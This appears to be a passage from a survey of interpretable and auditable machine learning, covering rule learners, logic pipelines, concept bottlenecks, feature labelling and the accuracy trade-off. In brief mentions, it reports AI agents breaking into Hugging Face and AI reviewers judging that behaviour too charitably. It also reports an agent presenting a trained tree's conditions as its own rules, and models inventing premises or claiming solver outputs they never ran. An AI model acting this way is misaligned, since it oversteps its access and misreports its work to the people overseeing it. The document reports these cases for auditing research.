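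Programs avoid this problem because a condition such as "contract is month-to-month" has the same answer whoever checks it. Kumar and colleagues cite a case where this was useful. The evaluator METR worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages when it investigated how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. AI agents could have classified the messages directly, but elsewhere in the investigation they had judged the behaviour they reviewed too charitably.

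A readable set of rules may also play no part in the final prediction. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn a rulebook in plain English and use it to generate training examples for a small language model. They then train that model further, and it predicts without seeing the rulebook. They call the rulebook a global explanation of the system, but the final model agreed with it on only 85–90% of test cases. For an auditor, the rulebook is therefore a surrogate, with the limits described earlier.

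### What readable rules can hide

Even when the rules are code that makes the predictions, a reader can miss serious faults in them. One of CLIPPER's rules predicts that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The comment in its code describes it as "High education, married, and consistent work hours", but the code also requires the person to be at least 30, which someone reading only the comment would miss. One rule in Zhou and colleagues' rulebook has a similar fault, because its name describes the exceptions to the rule instead of the cases it covers.

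The model had little evidence for the age test in the income rule. According to the log, the rule covered 17 high earners and 8 other people in the training data before the model added the test, and 17 and 6 afterwards, so the test rests on two people out of 250. Anti-discrimination laws also often protect age and marital status, the two traits the rule uses. If a lender used such a rule, someone reading the code could at least see both conditions and object.

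Proxies are harder to see. In a later round on the same data, the model tested a condition that required the person's relationship to be "Husband". The condition doesn't mention sex, but it would cover almost only men. The model didn't use it in the end, and the word "Husband" makes the problem easy to spot. A rule about postcodes or job titles could have a similar effect less obviously. To find it, an auditor has to check which people each rule covers, and that requires data on the protected trait.

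Other rules only repeat what was in the training examples. RuleChef produced a list of organisations that included the BBC and the House of Lords, and only 47% of the list's matches on unseen text were correct. Such a rule can't recognise an organisation that isn't on the list. Its low accuracy on new text is the clearest warning, because the list itself looks like general knowledge about institutions.

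Brittle patterns can be just as hard to spot. For patient notes, CLIPPER's model wrote a rule that returns "Female" if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". This works for a note that begins "A 31-year-old woman", but it would also match one about a man who caught an infection from a woman he lives with. Another rule might outvote it. An auditor can find such faults by writing a few awkward test cases, which is quick because running the rules takes almost no computation.

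It may also be unclear where the rules came from. Kumar and colleagues gave the whole learning task to several general coding agents and asked them to write a short list of rules. In 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's Sol model downloaded standard machine-learning software. In one of those runs, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's conditions into its answer, which looked like any other set of rules. When the researchers repeated the runs and banned this, Sol's average error on the seven main tables rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules were still faithful, since they produced the predictions, but they were not evidence of the model's own ability to write rules.

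A finished set of rules always gives the same answers, but repeating the learning process on the same data can produce a different set, because Kumar and colleagues left the model's randomness at its default setting. Two sets with similar accuracy may treat the same person differently. If each is wrong about 22% of people, they could disagree about as many as 44%. An auditor can test for this by learning the rules several times and counting how many decisions change.

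## Readable intermediate steps between input and prediction

RLIE, described above, has a language model judge which of two tweets is more emotional, then computes the prediction with ordinary arithmetic. Many systems share this design. An opaque component turns the input into something people can read, such as a list of facts or a set of scores for named concepts, and a transparent component uses that to make the prediction.

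An auditor can then check separately whether the system read the input correctly and whether the decision follows from that reading. The decision is usually easy to check because anyone can rerun the transparent part, but checking the reading means going back to the original document or table.

### Extracting facts for a fixed rule

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested this design on three tasks, including deciding whether evidence is hearsay. Under US federal rules, hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In one example, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and the testimony is offered to prove that he was.

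The system works in three steps:

1. A language model finds the relevant items in the text. Here they are the statement (what Susan told the witness), the claim it makes (Tom was in town) and the legal issue (whether Tom was in town).
2. The model answers a fixed list of true-or-false questions about these items, with a reason for each answer. It should find that Susan spoke outside the trial and that the evidence is meant to prove her claim.
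3. A symbolic reasoner called Pellet applies the legal rule to the answers.

Slightly simplified, the rule is:

```
if s is a statement
   and s was made out of court
   and s asserts a claim
   and s is offered on a legal issue
   and s is offered to prove that the claim is true:
       s is hearsay
```

Sadowski and Chudziak wrote the rule and the questions in advance, and the language model can't change them. The system also stores every answer, so an auditor can, for example, find all the statements that the model classified as made out of court.

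### One wrong fact

In another example, the evidence is that Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary robbed the bank. This isn't hearsay if it is used to prove that Arthur knew English, because it doesn't matter whether Mary robbed the bank. But suppose the model gets the last question wrong.

| Condition | Correct reading | Reading with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It is a statement | Yes | Yes |
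| Arthur made it out of court | Yes | Yes |
| It asserts a claim | Yes | Yes |
| It is offered on a legal issue | Yes | Yes |
| It is offered to prove the claim | No | Yes |
| **Reasoner's conclusion** | **Not hearsay** | **Hearsay** |

In the last column, the reasoner applies the rule correctly but reaches a false conclusion. An auditor who checked only the derivation would approve it, but one who compared the five answers with the text could find the wrong one, correct it and run the rule again.

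Mistakes are harder to find when the conclusion is "not hearsay". The rule doesn't apply if any condition is missing, so the model may have classified a condition as false or missed something. Sadowski and Chudziak tried to make the reason explicit by also asking the opposite questions, such as whether the statement was made in court, but average F1 fell from 79.8 to 74.8.

### What the reasoner contributed

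The other two tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract describes using a method for a certain purpose, and whether a statement about who can join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Each task had 94 test cases. The table shows the average F1 of 11 language models.

| Task | Model decides from a few examples | Model reasons step by step | Model extracts facts and decides | Model extracts facts, reasoner decides |
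|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Use of a method | 81.7 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Clinical trials | 70.8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 74.4 |
| **Average** | **75.2** | **74.1** | **70.1** | **79.8** |

The last two columns start from the same questions, so the average difference of 9.7 points is good evidence that a model shouldn't make the final decision itself. The largest difference, about 20 points, was on clinical trials. But the main condition in that task's rule is that the statement follows from the criteria, which is almost the whole question. When the model answers yes, the reasoner has little left to work out, so the difference probably reflects mistakes the model made when it had to decide a second time. An auditor can read this intermediate step but learns little from it, because it mostly repeats the answer.

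The hearsay conditions are more informative, but there the reasoner made almost no difference, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored slightly higher.

The overall improvement also looks larger in F1 than in accuracy. Average accuracy rose only from 78.4% when the model was given a few examples to 80.0% with the full system. The full system found more of the positive cases (84.7%, up from 69.0%), but a smaller share of the cases it flagged were actually positive (79.4%, down from 85.3%).

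The design fails when no rule determines the answer. Sadowski and Chudziak also tested it on diagnosing upper respiratory infections from symptoms and patient history, where the full system had an F1 of 14.5, compared with 97.9 for a model given a few examples. The system extracted the facts correctly, but several illnesses can cause the same symptoms. Forecasting has a similar problem, so rule learners such as CountTRuCoLa give each rule a confidence instead of treating it as a definition.

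Reviewers for the *Semantic Web* journal asked Sadowski and Chudziak for major revisions in spring 2026. One pointed out that the paper presents inspectability as an advantage but never uses it to analyse a failure. The reviewers also wanted an estimate of how much work it takes to write the rules and questions, and one asked whether the test cases had influenced those rules and questions.

### When the model writes the logic too

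Some systems have a language model translate the whole problem, including the premises, into formal logic, which creates more opportunities for error. *FOL-Proof* (2026) lists common mistakes, such as dropping a negation or adding a clause that the text doesn't support. A model can also put two names in the wrong order. If a news report says that Sudmark hosted a delegation from Norland and the model records the reverse, the earlier rule about visits will use a visit that never happened to predict an agreement with a confidence of 0.75.

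*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that two models failed in different ways. GPT-5 invented premises while writing the proof, which an auditor can detect by comparing the proof with the earlier translation of the premises. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises, and a language model acting as judge didn't detect the errors. A proof checker can't detect them either, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises it receives.

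A model may report a solver's result without running the solver. In legal tests, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models sometimes presented "entailment" or "contradiction" as a solver's output, although running their code gave "neutral". An auditor therefore needs the solver's own log.

*FOL-Proof* describes an automatic check of the translation. A conventional program produces a second translation from a linguistic analysis of the text, and a solver tests whether the two are logically equivalent. The check will be only as good as the linguistic analysis, but it gives the same result every time.

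### Choosing the best consistent combination

The integer linear program that Pauk and Pacheco used on the tweets from Congress also separates an opaque reading from a transparent decision. If $s_i(y_i)$ is the language model's score for label $y_i$ in part $i$ of the answer, the program's choice among the permitted combinations is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_i s_i(y_i)$$

One tweet described a congressman meeting veterans to discuss a healthcare programme for "rural vets". When the model labelled each part separately, it chose authority as the theme but gave the veterans a role from a different theme, "being loyal". The program changed the theme to care and the veterans' role to "target of care".

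An example with invented scores and only these two decisions shows how that could happen. The model gives the theme of authority a score of 0.40, care 0.35 and loyalty 0.25. For the veterans' role, it gives "being loyal" 0.45, "target of care" 0.40, and the highest-scoring role that fits authority 0.10.

| Theme | Veterans' role | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Being loyal | 0.85 | No |
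| Care | Target of care | 0.75 | Yes |
| Loyalty | Being loyal | 0.70 | Yes |
| Authority | Best authority role | 0.50 | Yes |

The program picks the second row, although neither label was the model's first choice. An auditor can repeat this calculation and see that the constraint ruled out the first row. But if the model had shifted 0.06 of its score from authority to loyalty, the program would have picked the third row, with 0.76, and both labels would have changed. The answer therefore depends mainly on the scores, and the program doesn't show why the model assigned them.

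The scores also depend on how researchers obtain them. Pauk and Pacheco tried five methods, including asking the model true-or-false questions and asking it how confident it was. With the same small Llama model and constraints, macro F1 on the roles ranged from 0.245 to 0.408 across the methods.

An answer can satisfy every constraint and still be mostly wrong. On a set of biomedical texts, one scoring method led to 364,712 violations of the coreference rule described earlier, and removing them lowered F1 from 0.357 to 0.305. If a model wrongly matches A with B and correctly matches B with C, also matching A with C would make the answer consistent but add a second mistake.

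### Valid forms with wrong values

Software can also force a model's output into a schema, a fixed list of fields with a permitted type of value for each. One method is to block any token that would break the format. A schema is useful for a hospital that needs to load the results into a database, but it guarantees only the form of the answer. If a clinic note doesn't mention hospitalisation and the field for it allows only yes or no, the model still has to pick one.

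In extraction tests, models often produce output that has a valid format but contains errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. In one domain of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF files, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test.

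A schema can make auditing easier by requiring evidence. For example, it could require the sentence from the note that supports each value, and a simple program could check that the sentence appears in the note. Someone would still have to judge whether the sentence supports the value.

### Concept bottlenecks

The readable step can also be inside a neural network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then uses them to predict the label:

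$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

In a well-known test on photographs of birds, the first part of the model, $g$, scores 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the second part, $f$, uses those scores to choose among 200 species. If $f$ is simple enough, an auditor can follow the decision. People can also correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. For instance, a radiologist could tell a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

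Developers can train the two parts separately or together. In joint training, the model minimises

$$\lambda L_c + L_y,$$

where $L_c$ measures errors in the concepts, $L_y$ measures errors in the label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. Joint training lets the model adjust its concept scores to improve the final prediction, and this can cause leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't mention.

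*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy data. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that.

Suppose two patients both have high-grade tumours, but only the second patient's cancer has spread. The model's score for high tumour grade is 0.80 for the first patient and 0.95 for the second, and it recommends treating the whole body if the score is above 0.9. Both concept predictions are correct, and a doctor would probably think the model was more certain about the second patient's tumour grade. If the doctor confirmed the first patient's grade by changing the score to 1, the model would recommend treating the whole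 body, although nothing suggests that the cancer has spread.

### Testing for leakage

A simple test is to replace all the predicted concepts with their true values. If the model relied only on the concepts, this should not make its predictions worse.

Parisini and colleagues compared two models on images of simple 3D shapes. Although both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the final task, they performed differently when given the true concepts. One did as well as a predictor trained on those concepts from the start, while the other, which was trained with a lower $\lambda$, fell 67 percentage points short.

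The test can miss leakage, because a model may do well with the true concepts and still use hidden information when it predicts them itself. Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure the extra information directly. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. The score compares how much the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the label with how much the true concept $c_i$ does.

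For example, suppose two yes/no concepts are independent, each is true half the time, and the label is yes if at least one is true. The uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits, and knowing the first concept's actual value removes 0.31 bits of it. If the predicted score for the first concept also encodes the second, knowing that score removes all 0.81 bits. The leakage score is then (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. A similar measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information concepts carry about each other.

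A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four types of model. The one with by far the lowest scores (0.0017 for concepts-task leakage and zero between concepts) predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leaked almost nothing because the model didn't use them to make its prediction. An auditor should also change some concepts and check that the prediction changes.

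### Can leakage be useful?

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each concept to yes or no before the second part receives it. In the cancer example, both patients would then get a 1 for high grade, and the model could no longer distinguish between them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits scales. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete list needs some leakage to be accurate, and that it can still respond properly to corrections if its developers train it to predict well from the true concepts.

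This is a reasonable case for leakage in a model that people use mainly for its accuracy, but it is less convincing for an audit. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. However, if the second part receives only yes/no concepts from a separately trained first part, those concepts determine the prediction. The prediction may be wrong because something is missing from the list, but an auditor can see what the list contains. With leakage, the missing information affects the prediction under another concept's name.

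### Naming features after training

Bottleneck models need people to choose the concepts in advance. An alternative is to let a network learn its own internal features and name them afterwards. *XNNTAB*, by Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), does this for tables. It trains an ordinary neural network and then uses a sparse autoencoder, described earlier, to split the network's last hidden layer into internal features. After some retraining, the score for each class is a weighted sum of these features:

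$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j f_j.$$

An auditor can read the weights and calculate exactly how much each feature contributed, but the features' names are less reliable. XNNTab names a feature by looking for a short rule that describes the training rows that activate it strongly. On a table of census records, the rule for one feature was "female, aged 18 or under, working 24 hours a week or less". Every training row that fits this rule activates the feature strongly, but only 236 of the 978 rows that activate it strongly fit the rule. For the other 742, the name misleads the auditor about why the feature was active.

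The prediction uses the feature's activation, not the rule, so the rule is a surrogate for the feature. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the features are named post hoc, and some features that affect predictions get no rule. The explanations can also be long. The average prediction used 3.3 active features on a table of spam emails, 28.7 on the census table and 115 on a table of forest types. Still, XNNTab's F1 was within one point of the original network's on all seven tables, so the auditor gets exact weights with little loss in performance.

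### Removing artefacts from clinical notes

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) use named internal features to change what a model relies on. Their system, CAST, uses hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. A model might learn to use artefacts such as line breaks or the placeholders that replace patients' names, which could correlate with deaths in one hospital's records but do not reflect a patient's health.

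CAST uses a sparse autoencoder to find internal features, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labels each one after reading the ten passages that activate it most. CAST then subtracts the features in the artefact set $A$ from the model's activations $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{j \in A} f_j d_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. Mu and Chen train the later layers on the result. The part of $h$ that the autoencoder can't reconstruct passes through unchanged, so some information about artefacts may remain.

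Gemini labelled every feature three times, and CAST removes a feature only if all three runs labelled it an artefact unrelated to mortality. Agreement on artefacts was fairly high, with a Fleiss' kappa (which extends the kappa described earlier to more than two sets of labels) of 0.75 to 0.81. But all three sets came from the same model, so they could contain the same mistake, and no clinicians checked them.

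With ClinicalBERT, a small model for medical text, and features from layer 11, CAST raised F1 from 0.260 to 0.296 at a cut-off probability of 0.5. When Mu and Chen chose the best cut-off for each model on validation data, F1 rose only from 0.294 to 0.300. None of their eight main comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement on that measure. The predicted probabilities became more accurate in seven of the eight, so CAST seems to help more with estimating the size of each patient's risk than with separating the patients who will die from those who won't.

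CAST also estimates how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction. On 30 notes, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.976 with the effects of removing the features. This is strong evidence about which features mattered, but their names are again less reliable. One feature that raises the predicted risk is labelled "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of a lung disease, in the main results. The appendix describes it as new or worsening symptoms in general, and its example mentions a high temperature, worsening pain and drainage. That looks like standard advice on when to call a doctor, which might itself be an artefact.

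Another feature that raises the predicted risk apparently represents a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is usually a healthy finding. The name may be wrong, or the model may have learned that doctors record this examination more often for sicker patients. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the name, but would know to investigate.

### A few readable checkpoints

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that language models should have several readable checkpoints inside them. People should be able to understand the value at each checkpoint, and changing it should change everything that depends on it. In Yang's example, a system handles a customer's refund request, and one checkpoint is the refund amount. If the system is about to refund $900 for a $90 purchase, the company can stop it before any money moves.

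Yang rejects weaker designs because methods that explain a finished prediction come too late to prevent harm, and a single bottleneck shows only one stage of a longer process. Yang also rejects making the whole model readable, because if each direction in a model's activations could represent only one concept, the model could store far fewer concepts than it can by superposition. This objection depends on the debate about neurons described earlier. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main function, making much more of the model readable might reduce its capacity less than Yang expects.

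The paper argues for a type of design and doesn't test a new system. Its two requirements don't rule out leakage. The tumour-grade score of 0.95 has a readable name, and changing it changes the recommendation, but it still carries hidden information. Checkpoints that allow only a few values would reduce this problem, because a yes/no answer can hold much less hidden information than a decimal score. The later parts of the system must also have no other route to the original input.

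Adding checkpoints also adds readings that can be wrong. If a system has four checkpoints and reads each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all four correctly only about 81% of the time. But the checkpoints let an auditor trace an incorrect refund to the step that caused it.

Yang sees the lack of a general vocabulary for checkpoints as a major obstacle. Experts can write one for a narrow task, but nobody has produced one that covers everything a language model can discuss. Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, tried to write down general knowledge by hand but never covered that range. The lack matters less for refunds or clinic forms, because staff already have names for most of what they need to check.

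## What readable models cost in accuracy

Many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate than an opaque one. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later published a chart that showed methods becoming harder to explain as they became more accurate. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and its axes had no units.

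Rudin calls the idea that there is necessarily a trade-off a myth, particularly for tables whose columns have clear meanings. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. From data on Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced this instead:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:              predict arrest
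else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:  predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:           predict arrest
else:                                         predict no arrest
```

On the Broward County data, the short list and the model that needs a 130-entry form had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. Clerks are also less likely to make a mistake when filling in the short list. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

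However, COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would count as readable if the owner published it. The example shows that the courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model. It is weaker evidence that a model with three rules can be as accurate as a complex one.

### Why simple models can do as well

Rudin's more general argument starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crime differently.

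Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers, with two columns:

| Missed a payment before? | High card debt? | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| No | No | 40 | 11 | 29 |

A rule that predicts default after a missed payment correctly classifies 68 borrowers, as does a rule that uses only card debt. Predicting default if either condition holds classifies 70 correctly. No model can do better with these columns, however many parameters it has, because borrowers with identical rows had different outcomes.

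Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, found the same pattern in real loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. They tried seven types of model, including an eight-layer neural network and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%, and a readable model scored highest. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain opaque models, and the organisers had thought no readable model could match their accuracy.

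The argument can also be stated mathematically. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, meaning that the two behave almost alike. If the set of nearly best models contains everything within $\delta$ of some complex model, it must also contain a simple model. The argument depends on both conditions. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) notes that it is hard in practice to prove that the set contains a readable model for a particular table, and that finding one can be even harder.

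Random outcomes help enlarge the set of models with similar accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise makes it easier for a complex model to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts then get better results on new data by restricting themselves to simpler models, many of which score about the same. The argument doesn't apply to tasks where the input determines the answer, such as identifying a chair in a photograph, and Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in computer vision and language.

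Equally accurate models can make different decisions, which is a problem for auditors. In the invented example, the two single-column rules are equally accurate but disagree about 20 of the 100 borrowers. The FICO models also relied on different columns. Scrambling an outside estimate of credit risk raised loss, a measure of error, by 18% for the boosted trees but only 2% for logistic regression. A bank that uses a readable model can tell an applicant exactly why it declined the loan, but an equally good model might have approved the loan or declined it for another reason.

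### Evidence from many tables

Rudin also thinks Breiman compared complex models with readable ones that were too weak, such as linear models. In a linear model, each extra year of age has to change the predicted risk by the same amount. A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the straight lines with curves:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

Each $f_j$ depends on one column, so an auditor can plot it. In a model that predicts reoffending, the curve for age might fall steeply at first and then level off. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of columns.

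Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tables. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tables. Their conclusion rules out a general law, but an opaque model could still perform better on a particular table.

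Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of readable methods on more tables in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They ran nine methods on 137 tables where the task was to predict a number, and seven on 79 tables where it was to choose between two classes. Their total of sixteen methods counts four twice because those four were used for both tasks.

The choice of method mattered a lot for predicting numbers. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a type of GAM built from small trees, did best, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models were near the bottom. In two-class classification, EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind, but the other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues couldn't rank them reliably. They also couldn't predict from a table's size,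 noise or class balance which classifier would do best. The classification results roughly fit the near-equal argument, but the study doesn't test it directly because it compares readable models only with each other, not with opaque ones.

Small models also take longer to find. CORELS and similar programs look for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{training mistakes}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f),$$

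where $n$ is the number of training rows and size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the rows. Ordinary tree learners choose one split at a time and never search for the best tree as a whole. In Billa and colleagues' tests, a program that does, called GOSDT, produced much smaller trees with nearly the same accuracy, but took about 100 times as long. The limit for training any one model was five minutes on a single processor core, so for most organisations this is probably a minor expense.

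### Tabular foundation models

The strongest opaque alternatives to readable models on tables are now tabular foundation models, the networks described earlier that classify the rows of an unfamiliar table from labelled examples. Developers train many of them on artificial tables, and the models then make predictions for a real table without further training.

TabArena is a public benchmark with 51 tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in its top ten is either a tabular foundation model or a heavily tuned system that combines many models. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists EBMs and logistic regression among the methods on the benchmark, so these readable methods rank below the top ten.

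It is hard to tell how far behind readable models are in accuracy, because TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system based on how often one method beats another. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version led every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning at least 76% of comparisons. TabPFN-3.5 leads Google's TabFM by 84 points, which means winning about 62%. A model could earn either lead by being 0.1 or 10 percentage points more accurate on most tables.

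Scores on individual tables suggest that the margins are often small. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on eight medical tables, using a score where 1 is perfect. On a diabetes table, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 and XGBoost, a standard version of boosted trees, scored 0.828. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs. XGBoost scored higher on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. Both models are opaque, so these results show only that two strong opaque methods can score similarly on some tables.

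Training only on artificial tables also prevents a model from memorising what happened to real companies. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, used TabFM, which was trained this way, to predict whether companies' earnings would rise or fall the following year. It was more accurate than a fine-tuned language model and several tree-based models.

### Why scores on knowledge graphs settle less than they seem to

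For temporal knowledge graphs, the same method can score differently in different papers. TLogic's MRR on ICEWS14 is 39.0 in the LLM-DA paper but 42.5 in both Gastinger and colleagues' tests and *Strikingness-Aware Evaluation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Huang, Zhang and Wei, 2026). This 3.5-point gap is larger than LLM-DA's gain over the neural model it builds on. Different settings or different ways of removing other true answers from the ranking might explain it, but the published scores alone don't show which.

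The measured accuracy gap depends just as much on which neural models the rules are compared with. On ICEWS14, CountTRuCoLa's rules came within about one point of the best neural model in that paper's comparison. Huang and colleagues report 48.8 on the same dataset for LogCL, a neural model that learns from both recent and older facts. If the two sets of scores are comparable, as TLogic's matching results suggest, the readable rules score almost four points below LogCL.

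Another problem is that language models may have read about the events they are supposed to forecast. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026) tested a related task, extracting dated facts from text. Amalvy and Huang used TLogic to generate 4,200 plausible facts about the future, removed impossible ones (such as a city supervising someone's doctorate), and had a language model describe the rest in prose. A leading extraction system based on language models did worse on these descriptions than on texts about known facts.

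In that test, the prompt contained the answer, and familiarity still seems to have helped. TLogic's guesses may also be odd enough to make extraction harder for other reasons. Familiarity could help more in forecasting, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The earlier experiments with shuffled country names found little sign of such recall, though they don't rule it out for newer models.

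A model can also score well on these tests by predicting that past events will recur, as the recurrency baseline showed. According to a figure cited by Huang and colleagues, over 80% of events in the ICEWS data had happened before. Gastinger and colleagues' figure for ICEWS14 is much lower, at 52.4%, probably because that dataset covers a single year, which gives events less time to recur.

Huang and colleagues therefore give surprising events more weight. They use simple rules to estimate how strongly the history supports the event that happened and the alternatives to it, and then give the event a score $s$ from 0 (routine) to 1 (surprising). France consulting Germany scores 0.005, while Malaysia signing an agreement with Hong Kong scores 0.682. For the correct answer's rank $r_i$ on each query, the new measure is

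$$\text{weighted MRR} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i + 0.1)/r_i}{\sum_i (s_i + 0.1)}.$$

Suppose a model ranks the correct answer first for nine routine events with $s = 0$ and tenth for one surprising event with $s = 1$. Its ordinary MRR is 0.91, but its weighted MRR is 0.51, because the surprising event counts eleven times as much as each routine one.

| Method on ICEWS14 | How it forecasts | Ordinary MRR | Weighted MRR |
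|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrency baseline | Repeats past facts | 37.1 | 19.5 |
| TLogic | Rules | 42.5 | 24.9 |
| RE-GCN | Neural network | 42.4 | 29.9 |
| TiRGN | Neural network | 44.5 | 30.4 |
| LogCL | Neural network | 48.8 | 38.2 |

TLogic and RE-GCN score the same on the ordinary measure, but RE-GCN leads by five points when surprising events are given more weight. Using readable rules therefore seems to reduce accuracy mainly on surprising events, which are the ones forecasters would most like to predict.

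The comparison is somewhat unfair to TLogic, however. Huang and colleagues find their rules with TLogic's method and score them similarly, by confidence and age. An event counts as surprising largely because rules like TLogic's would have favoured something else, so some of TLogic's drop follows from the definition. Six graduate students who judged which of two events was more striking mostly agreed with the scores, with an average kappa of 0.70. Their agreement supports the definition of surprise but doesn't remove the bias against TLogic.

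The language models' accuracy fell on the weighted measure at least as much as that of the rules. GenTKG, a fine-tuned language model, ranked the right answer first for 37.0% of queries on the ordinary measure and 18.3% on the weighted one. The figures for TLogic, which uses rules, were 33.2% and 16.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the language models' drop to limited prompt length, which usually leaves room only for facts directly connected to the query.

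### Do people understand the rules?

Giving up accuracy for a readable model makes sense only if people can use what they read. Most comparisons measure the model's size rather than whether people can use it. Billa and colleagues count the nodes in a tree or the columns in a formula, and acknowledge that these counts can't show whether a tree is easier to understand than a formula.

A model's size affects how easily people can check its decisions. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can keep seven items in mind at once, give or take two. Someone can check any decision by the three-rule list above in a few seconds. The additive model that Rudin and colleagues fitted to the FICO data has 11 columns, so explaining one decision means looking up 11 scores and adding them, which is easy on paper but hard to do mentally.

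A model can also be readable in principle without seeming clear to its users. Researchers in Magdeburg and Würzburg asked people to judge different kinds of model, in a study summarised in OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*. The models fell into three groups rather than along a smooth curve from accurate to explainable, and users found tree-based models the easiest to understand. With more complex data, the accuracy gap between models grew while the gap in how well people understood them shrank, so readable models may add the least understanding where they lose the most accuracy. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, cite a study of public policy that also found readable models were not inherently more explainable, although it found no direct trade-off with accuracy either.

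How clear people find a model only partly shows how well they can check it. A user may miss a bad split in a tree they find clear, or be able to recalculate a formula they find confusing. For an audit, a better test would be to give people a model with a known fault and count how many find it.

There is some practical evidence that experts can use readable models in this way. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using messy records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and make the predictions more accurate. Readability can also show what a model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

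### Where opaque models have an advantage

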